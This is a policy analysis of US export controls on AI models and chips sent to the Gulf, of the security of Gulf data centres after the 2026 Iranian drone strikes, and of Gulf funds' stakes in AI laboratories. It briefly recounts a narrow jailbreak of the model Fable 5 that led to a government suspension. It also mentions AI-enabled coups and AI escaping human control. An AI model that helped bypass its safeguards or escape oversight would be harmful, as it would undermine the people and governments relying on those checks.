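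Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter did not explain the concern in detail. The company understood the concern to be a narrow jailbreak, in which a user asked Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the demonstration it had seen revealed a few minor, known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Before release, it had tested Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours with the US and British governments and others, and no tester had found a universal jailbreak.

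Anthropic had an obvious commercial reason to play down the danger, and the government did not publish the evidence outsiders would need to judge how serious it was. But the company's objection to the standard was reasonable. It expects every model to remain vulnerable to some jailbreaks, so a general rule of recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would stop almost all new releases. Anthropic still thought the government should be able to block unsafe models, through a clear legal process based on technical facts.

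The Commerce Department treated the model itself, rather than its weights or code, as a controlled technology, and the law firm Mayer Brown could not find an earlier case in which the department had done so. The department also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software usually was not one. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's authority.

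Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June, allowing some trusted partners and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic said the government had approved the model for American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The restriction on Fable 5 remained until 30 June, when Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models after BIS reviewed the diversion risks. Fortune (2026) reports that he described the intervening work with Anthropic as making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests. According to DW, Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively.

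Anthropic's customers in the Gulf lost both models along with everyone else, though they could still use its other models. The UAE and Qatar got no exemption, even though both already belonged to Pax Silica and their state funds had invested in Anthropic. When Mythos 5 began to return, American infrastructure operators were the first to regain access, which would not have helped a power company in Abu Dhabi. The UAE's better export status, which began ten days after the restriction ended, would not protect it from a similar order, because the July list covers chips and other goods but not access to models.

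A State Department representative told The National that American technological dominance and protecting critical technologies were "not mutually exclusive". Helberg said at the same Pax Silica event that the government thought about danger in terms of critical infrastructure and cybersecurity. He said officials were managing the release of advanced models carefully so that friendly countries did not suffer attacks "in unintended ways". This is closer to frontier safety than his comments on the COP, because it concerns what a model can do and includes protecting other countries. But he did not mention biological weapons or loss of control.

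Lutnick's order also resembled a capability threshold in that the government acted when it thought a model had become too dangerous to leave available. But a safety rule would normally have applied to Americans as well. If Fable 5 could help a beginner attack a power grid, it could help an American criminal do so, yet the order would have let Americans keep their access if Anthropic had been able to check nationality. The government was mainly trying to keep a powerful tool from foreign rivals, as it does with chips.

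The more lasting change may be in how companies release models. On the day Lutnick relaxed the order, another AI developer said it had previewed its new models to the government and, at the government's request, was releasing them first to a small group of partners. Mayer Brown quotes the company as hoping for "a repeatable process for future model releases". Such a process could include the tests that the chip conditions lack. It would cover American models running in Abu Dhabi, but it is less clear that Washington could require it for a model G42 had trained itself, especially now that BIS has dropped its control on model weights.

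### Should the licence terms be public?

In January 2026, Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute called the requirements on G42 and Humain a vague mandate and asked the Commerce Department to publish them. He thought clear standards for physical security, cybersecurity and technology leaks would help chipmakers and data-centre operators invest with confidence. He also wanted a delivery timetable, because chips lose much of their value when newer ones appear. His argument was mainly commercial, but publication would also let safety researchers see whether the terms include any rules on training or testing.

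Officials have not publicly answered the request in detail, beyond the Commerce Department's earlier promise that BIS would monitor compliance. Helberg promised "total transparency" through the COP, but he meant transparency for American policymakers, so the public would still have to trust them.

There are good reasons to keep some of the terms secret. Publishing them could help thieves by revealing guard schedules, or competitors by revealing G42's customers. BIS can also adapt private conditions to each site and change them quickly if it discovers a weakness. Officials negotiating with Saudi Arabia may not want to reveal what the UAE accepted.

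These reasons do not justify keeping everything secret. In its 2025 guidelines, BIS published requirements that server halls have no windows and be protected by either roving guards at all hours or intruder alarms with a 15-minute response time. A government can publish such standards without revealing a building's layout. Without helping smugglers, it could also disclose whether the terms limit large training runs, whether they require safety tests and who audits compliance.

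Unclear rules have already caused problems. Mondaq describes a risk that companies would accidentally break the law, because BIS had stopped enforcing the diffusion rule's new requirements without formally removing them. Holland & Knight (2026) adds that a decision by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, increased the confusion, although the office cannot force BIS to enforce a rule. In late August 2026, the federal regulations still contained the detailed security guidelines for foreign data centres that BIS had abandoned (CustomsMobile, *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*), but exporters could not read the security rules it was applying to G42.

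The secret terms could include a safety test, but this seems unlikely. The Commerce Department described the terms as covering security and reporting, and G42 has publicised its access controls and staff checks as proof that it meets them. G42 also wants people to know about its frontier safety framework, so it would have had good reason to mention any US requirement to test models for biological or cyber risks.

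## Do Gulf data centres and Gulf money raise or lower the risk?

Gulf hosting probably raises catastrophic risk a little, because it gives more people a chance to steal model weights and makes American laboratories depend on governments they don't control. The effect is small so far, since few of the planned data centres are running. During the 2026 war with Iran, drones knocked out Amazon data centres in two Gulf states, a danger that earlier security plans had mostly ignored. Gulf money has had less visible effect than hosting. Funds from Abu Dhabi, Qatar and Saudi Arabia own shares in three leading laboratories, but none of the funds is publicly known to have asked a laboratory to be more or less careful.

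### The case against hosting

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made one of the best-known arguments against putting AI data centres in the Gulf in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). He assumed that AI would soon determine which countries were militarily dominant, and that whoever controls a building can eventually get at what is inside it. If both are true, a laboratory that runs its best models in a Gulf monarchy may have the model weights stolen, and the host government could seize the whole cluster in a crisis.

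A thief could carry a stolen model out on a portable drive, because a trillion weights stored at one byte each take up only a terabyte. In 2024, Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, listed 38 ways to attack model weights, including bribing staff and tampering with equipment. They also thought that no developer could yet reliably keep out the most capable intelligence agencies, so weights would be at risk even in a Texas data centre. Building in Abu Dhabi adds another set of guards and engineers, and another government that could put pressure on them.

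A host government that seized Stargate UAE would also have the chips to run any model whose weights were stored there. Most thieves lack those chips, because running a frontier model for many users at once takes thousands of them. OpenAI could stop sending newer models, so the stolen one would gradually fall behind, but it could still do a lot of damage in the meantime.

No theft of a frontier model from a Gulf data centre has become public since 2025. This is only slightly reassuring, because a competent spy would keep a theft secret and there has been little to steal. However, Microsoft said in November 2025 that it was using its chips in the UAE to provide models including OpenAI's, so some valuable weights may already have been there.

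G42's history worries some American politicians. Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale* cites a Financial Times report that US intelligence had caught G42 supplying American technology that helped improve China's missiles. The underlying intelligence is secret, and the senators' staff wrote the document to criticise President Trump. But if the Financial Times report is accurate, G42, which is meant to guard American chips, has already passed on American technology once.

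Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, has argued since before the war that building data centres in the Gulf makes the United States rely too heavily on other countries for something essential to its economy and security, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). His argument rests on the assumptions that American companies would struggle to replace the capacity quickly and that Washington's main threat, refusing to send more chips, becomes weaker once the first ones are installed.

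That second assumption is only partly right. Chips lose much of their value within a few years, so a host that wants to stay competitive has to keep buying them, and each purchase gives Washington another chance to set terms. But the United States gave up much of this leverage before most of the chips had arrived. In March 2026, with the UAE under Iranian fire, Helberg said that a meeting on AI cooperation would "reaffirm how much we value our bilateral relationship", and The National reported that the White House planned to "double down" on Gulf partnerships. In July, BIS let G42 receive chips without a licence, citing the UAE's support in the war as one reason. American leverage therefore shrank because Washington needed an ally, a cause missing from the usual argument about installed chips.

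The last objection is that advanced AI could make the host governments less dependent on people's cooperation. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that rulers have always needed soldiers, police and officials to obey them, and that AI could do enough of their work to make their consent unnecessary. The paper's argument covers all countries, including democracies. In the Gulf monarchies, parliaments and courts do little to restrain the ruler, so the need for other people's cooperation is one of the few limits left, and losing it could matter more than elsewhere.

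A government using AI for repression could, like a home-made virus or an AI that escapes human control, cause very large harm that is hard to reverse. The government wouldn't need to host the AI, since it could rent it from abroad, but a local cluster would make it harder for an American company to cut it off. The UAE's AI agents have so far been for tax audits and customer service, and there is no public evidence that it has used frontier models to replace soldiers or police.

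### What the war showed

Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the UAE on 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. Another drone exploded near a third site, in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, which studies data-centre reliability, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of this size, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. A second Bahrain site was damaged in April, EnterpriseAM reports.

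Amazon divides its UAE operation into three zones so that customers can keep working if one fails. The strikes took two of them offline at once. Separate zones work well against a fire or a power cut, which usually affects one building, but an attacker can target several.

The disruption lasted much longer than a normal outage. Fires started, the authorities cut the power, and the water used to fight the fires ruined more equipment, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*. Banking apps and company systems went down. Six months later, more than 130 services were still disrupted in the UAE and 140 in Bahrain, and Amazon had restored only five in each country. In September the company said it had run out of ways to recover data that its Bahrain customers hadn't already moved.

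All of this was costly, but none of it was an AI catastrophe. A laboratory normally keeps copies of its weights in several places, so a strike on one building would interrupt a model without destroying it. About six analysts consulted by CNN thought wider Iranian strikes would hurt the Gulf's economies but not bring down the global internet or the American economy, according to Știrile ProTV's *Iranul amenință centrele de date din Golf*. Mohsen Rezaei, who heads Iran's Supreme National Security Council, had claimed they would cause a new Great Depression.

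The risk would grow if hospitals, power companies or ministries came to depend on AI running in a few local buildings. The UAE plans to run half of its federal government on AI agents, with most of the systems on government infrastructure. If those agents stopped during a war, officials would have to take over the work just when they were busiest, and after a few years of relying on agents, some may have forgotten how to do it.

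An attack could also weaken other kinds of security. Firefighters and repair crews would need to enter buildings that few people can normally enter, and engineers may copy data in a hurry. A fire would also make chips harder to count, since an operator could report some as destroyed and sell them, so inspectors would need a way to check the wreckage. There is no evidence that anyone sold chips this way in 2026, and Amazon's damaged sites were ordinary cloud facilities, not large AI clusters.

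*Trump helped build the Middle East's AI ambitions* (Liu and Eadicicco, 2026) quotes Ginger Matchett of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, as saying that security planning had focused on cyberattacks rather than drones or missiles. The article adds that strikes on desalination plants could deprive data centres of cooling water. Winter-Levy told EnterpriseAM that data centres are "soft targets", too big and too easy to find on a map to protect fully.

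American involvement in Gulf data centres reassures Washington about its chips, but it may also make the data centres more attractive targets for Iran. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) argues that Washington turned investment in them into a loyalty test and then used them for military purposes. The magazine's publisher, the Quincy Institute, generally opposes American military involvement abroad, but Iranian threats fit the argument fairly well. In March, Iran's Revolutionary Guards named 18 companies as possible targets, including G42 and several American technology firms.

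The UAE has started to change its data centre plans. The Straits Times reports that Stargate UAE is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has attacked. Work there is expected to continue with extra protection against air attack. For the rest of the campus, officials are considering several smaller sites, underground halls, interceptors, jamming equipment and blast-resistant concrete. They may put the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains.

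Spreading the campus out would make it harder for Iran to disable but could make theft easier, because each new site needs its own guards and engineers, and sensitive data has to travel between sites. Jesse Marks, who runs the consultancy Rihla Research & Advisory, suggested contracts that would let companies move critical AI systems to allied countries "within minutes of a disruption", according to Semafor's *Gulf AI infrastructure faces its first stress test* (2026). That would keep services running, but the backup site would need its own copy of the weights in advance, which would also have to be protected. Putting servers underground costs more but helps against both drones and intruders.

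Money may determine the risk before any of these plans do. The Wall Street Journal puts the cost of a gigawatt of AI capacity at $50 billion or more, so the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE could contain about $10 billion of equipment and buildings, less than 200 miles from Iran. People familiar with the project told the newspaper in September that OpenAI still had not signed a lease. OpenAI did not comment to the Journal but told Reuters that month that it was making good progress with the UAE. If OpenAI never moves in, the risk to its weights in Abu Dhabi will be much smaller than supporters or critics expected in 2025.

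Other companies are still investing. Microsoft said in September that it would put more than $10 billion into Gulf technology by 2030, although only $2 billion of that was new. It is also building a 200-megawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi. Tahir Gok, a consultant on data centres in the Middle East, told EnterpriseAM that construction had generally continued, but the boards of several international developers had become more cautious about investing more.

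### Would refusal be safer?

Supporters of hosting data centres in the Gulf usually start with competition from China. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, defended the May 2025 deals by arguing that refusing them would push the Gulf states towards Chinese technology. In January 2026, Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute argued more broadly that leadership in AI depends on having the most computing power, so the United States should expand abroad faster than China can. He added that clear rules for buying American chips would encourage poorer countries to choose them over Chinese ones.

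This depends on China having enough good chips to sell. In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year and would probably deliver most of them inside China. Soliman estimates that a gigawatt of data-centre capacity needs roughly 500,000 chips. Huawei's chips are also weaker than Nvidia's best. China could therefore have supplied a useful national cluster in 2025, but nothing close to the scale of the Abu Dhabi campus.

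The Gulf's behaviour since then also suggests that the threat was weaker than Sacks implied. G42 waited until November 2025 for its approval and did not go back to Chinese suppliers. Natasha Ahmed, also of the Atlantic Council, thinks the Gulf states will find it hard to reduce their dependence on American technology, according to Tiền Phong's *Tham vọng lớn của vùng Vịnh mắc kẹt giữa làn đạn Iran*. But G42 faced only a delay, and Chinese chips are improving. A permanent American ban might have led Abu Dhabi to keep its Chinese partners and accept slower machines, and Washington would then know much less about what happened in Abu Dhabi's data centres.

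Another reply is that American companies will control most of the capacity. According to Reuters reports cited by the Senate Banking Democrats, a preliminary agreement in May 2025 would have let the UAE import 500,000 advanced chips a year. G42 would have received 100,000 of them, and the other 400,000 would have gone to American companies such as Microsoft and Oracle.

The approvals that followed do not clearly show this pattern. G42's 35,000 GB300 chips are equivalent to roughly 280,000 older A100s, more than three times what Microsoft said it had licences for in the UAE. Oracle and others also had approvals, but their sizes are not public, so American companies may still have had more in total. BIS's July 2026 list does not show how the supply is divided between G42 and the American companies.

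A chip count also doesn't show who controls the chips, because one company can own chips that others operate. Epoch AI expects G42 to own the chips in Stargate UAE, while EnterpriseAM describes OpenAI and Oracle as the operators. An American operator can decide who logs in, encrypt the weights and notice an intrusion quickly, but it cannot stop the host country's army from entering the building. American operation therefore protects well against a dishonest employee but much less well against the host government.

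The most hopeful argument is that hosting data centres in the Gulf lets Washington impose standards. Soliman thinks that building to American security rules will keep the region "anchored to the American technology stack". Washington has partly set such standards for chip diversion, but not for dangerous capabilities, since no published condition on US chips requires a safety test.

The Senate Banking Democrats think the influence runs partly the other way. They object that G42, which has had close ties to Chinese companies, proposed a framework for tracking American chips and wants other countries to adopt it. A company whose chip supply is at stake could write standards it can easily meet. But G42 knows its data centres better than American officials do, so it makes sense for it to draft the technical details if someone independent then checks them.

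A complete refusal would probably have reduced the risk of weight theft but left Washington with less influence over the UAE's own AI. A safer compromise would be to let the Gulf run ordinary models for local customers and keep the most capable ones elsewhere until the security is proven. The diffusion rule's control on model weights was meant to do something similar. Since BIS deleted that control, it has mainly been up to the laboratories to decide where their most capable models run, and some of them have taken money from Gulf governments.

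### What the Gulf funds own

| Laboratory | Gulf investor | Known investments | Who controls the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) | Joined the $13 billion round of September 2025 and the $30 billion round of February 2026 | Seven founders and an independent trust |
| Anthropic | MGX | Co-led the February 2026 round and joined a later one | The same |
| OpenAI | MGX | Joined the $6.6 billion round of October 2024 | A board appointed by OpenAI's non-profit foundation |
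| xAI | MGX and QIA | Joined the $6 billion round of December 2024 | Elon Musk |
| xAI | Humain | Announced a $3 billion investment in February 2026 | Elon Musk, through SpaceX, which bought xAI |

The totals are for whole rounds, so they don't show what each fund paid. Anthropic lists MGX as one of five co-leaders of the February round and QIA as one of dozens of other significant investors. GIC, a Singaporean state fund that co-led the later round, names MGX but not QIA among the significant investors. It also names Situational Awareness LP, the fund of Aschenbrenner, one of the sharpest critics of Gulf clusters. He therefore owns part of the same company as MGX, although he objected to where laboratories put their machines, not to who else bought their shares.

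Neither fund can outvote Anthropic's founders. They also can't choose most of its directors, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of the board. The trust is meant to have five independent trustees with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. These limits protect Anthropic's decisions fairly well while enough founders stay. If fewer than three founders remain in their joint company for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which their special voting share disappears, International Business Times reports. MGX's ordinary shares could then carry more weight in shareholder votes, though the trust would keep its powers.

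OpenAI may be more exposed to Gulf pressure because it depends more on Abu Dhabi. *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that ADNOC, the state oil company, agreed a multi-year partnership with OpenAI and G42 in November 2026. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that regional funds were also discussing joining a new funding round of $20 billion to $30 billion. If OpenAI takes the money and moves into Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi will be its investor, customer and landlord. Emirati officials could then make OpenAI think carefully before refusing a request, even without a board seat.

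### Amodei's memo

Anthropic had once turned down Saudi funding, according to a CNBC report cited by The American Bazaar. That was in 2024, when the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling its Anthropic shares. A company owned by Abu Dhabi's Mubadala bought about $500 million of them, so Anthropic already had an Emirati-owned shareholder, although the payment went to FTX.

In July 2025, WIRED obtained a Slack message in which Dario Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar, and admitted that this would probably "enrich dictators". The Decoder's *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quotes him explaining that the Middle East had at least $100 billion to offer, and that it would be "substantially harder to stay on the frontier" without that money. He was unhappy about the decision, but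 thought a business could hardly promise that no bad person would ever profit from its success.

The change was awkward because Amodei had previously argued that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world. According to WIRED, he still opposed large training clusters in the region because they could give authoritarian governments military power or leverage over democracies. He wanted purely financial investment, but recognised that the hope of more money later could give the investors some soft power. He told staff that Anthropic should hold firm if the investors asked for anything else.

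Amodei's argument depends on the claims that Anthropic needed the money to stay at the frontier and that the world is safer if it does. The first claim looks weaker now than in 2025. QIA and MGX were two of many investors in rounds that also attracted American funds, banks and GIC. Anthropic could probably have raised most of the money without them, though Amodei couldn't have known that at the time, and the size of the Gulf share is still secret. The second claim is the basis of Anthropic's whole strategy, and people who think the company mostly speeds up the AI race will reject that claim whoever provides the money.

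The distinction between Gulf money and Gulf data centres is sensible, because a data centre's owner might be able to copy a model's weights, while a shareholder with few votes can't. But it misses a drawback of the funding, which is that every Gulf fund that makes a large profit on Anthropic has more to spend on its own chips and data centres. MGX's unrealised gain of about $20 billion would pay for roughly 400 megawatts of data centre capacity at the price the Wall Street Journal gives.

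### Have investors pressed for safety?

Investors have pressed a laboratory over who runs it. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, Thrive Capital and other investors wanted him back, most of the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. The dispute wasn't only about safety, but it showed that investors who don't control a board can help defeat it when employees side with them. MGX did not yet own OpenAI shares.

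No Gulf fund is publicly known to have applied similar pressure. The best test so far came in September 2026, when Amodei published his call to pace frontier development. MGX and QIA held shares in Anthropic, which was about to go public, so they had an obvious reason to dislike a promise to slow down, but neither is known to have objected. They may have complained privately, or they may not have minded because Amodei wanted the whole industry to slow down together, which would have hurt Anthropic less than pausing alone.

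MGX could have a reason to favour caution because it owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. When one beats the other, MGX's losses on one partly offset its gains on the other, but a serious accident that led governments to restrict the industry would hurt all of its stakes together. Economists have long argued that common ownership can make companies compete less fiercely. Here it might help safety, if MGX used its influence to ask for shared testing standards. But MGX also invests in data centres, which earn more when laboratories train bigger models, and there is no public evidence that it has asked for such standards.

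### The allegation about chips and cryptocurrency

The Democratic minority on the Senate Banking Committee alleges that Emirati money may have influenced American chip policy. *American National Security for Sale*, a report by their staff, describes a deal made four days before President Trump took office in January 2025. A company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon, who controls G42, agreed to buy 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, for $500 million. Trump family entities reportedly received at least $187 million up front. At least $31 million reportedly went to the family of Steve Witkoff, a co-founder of World Liberty and the president's envoy to the Middle East.

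Peng Xiao and G42's general counsel then joined World Liberty's board. In May 2025 World Liberty announced that MGX would use World Liberty's digital currency to invest $2 billion in Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The Senate staff list ten later actions that benefited the UAE, including the end of the diffusion rule, the preliminary agreement on 500,000 chips and the approval of 35,000 for G42. They say these actions "raise the possibility" of a pay-to-play scheme, but don't claim that one took place.

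World Liberty denied that the investment had anything to do with chips and said neither Trump nor Witkoff had been involved in it. Trump said he did not know about the deal and that his sons were handling the business. The White House denied any conflict of interest.

The Senate staff's evidence is mainly the payments, the overlapping people and the order of events, most of it from newspaper investigations. They present no message or witness connecting the payments to a chip decision. Some of the ten actions also have simpler explanations. The end of the diffusion rule helped dozens of countries, and Saudi Arabia's Humain got the same number of chips as G42 without a reported stake in World Liberty. The July 2026 rule fits the allegation better, because it favoured the UAE and G42 over Saudi Arabia and Humain. But BIS had other reasons for that, including the war.

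Even if no bribe was involved, the deal makes American oversight of G42 harder to trust. Officials who find a security problem in G42's data centres would have to report it to an administration whose president's family has done business with the man who controls the company. That administration will also decide whether to renew G42's approval when it expires in April 2027.
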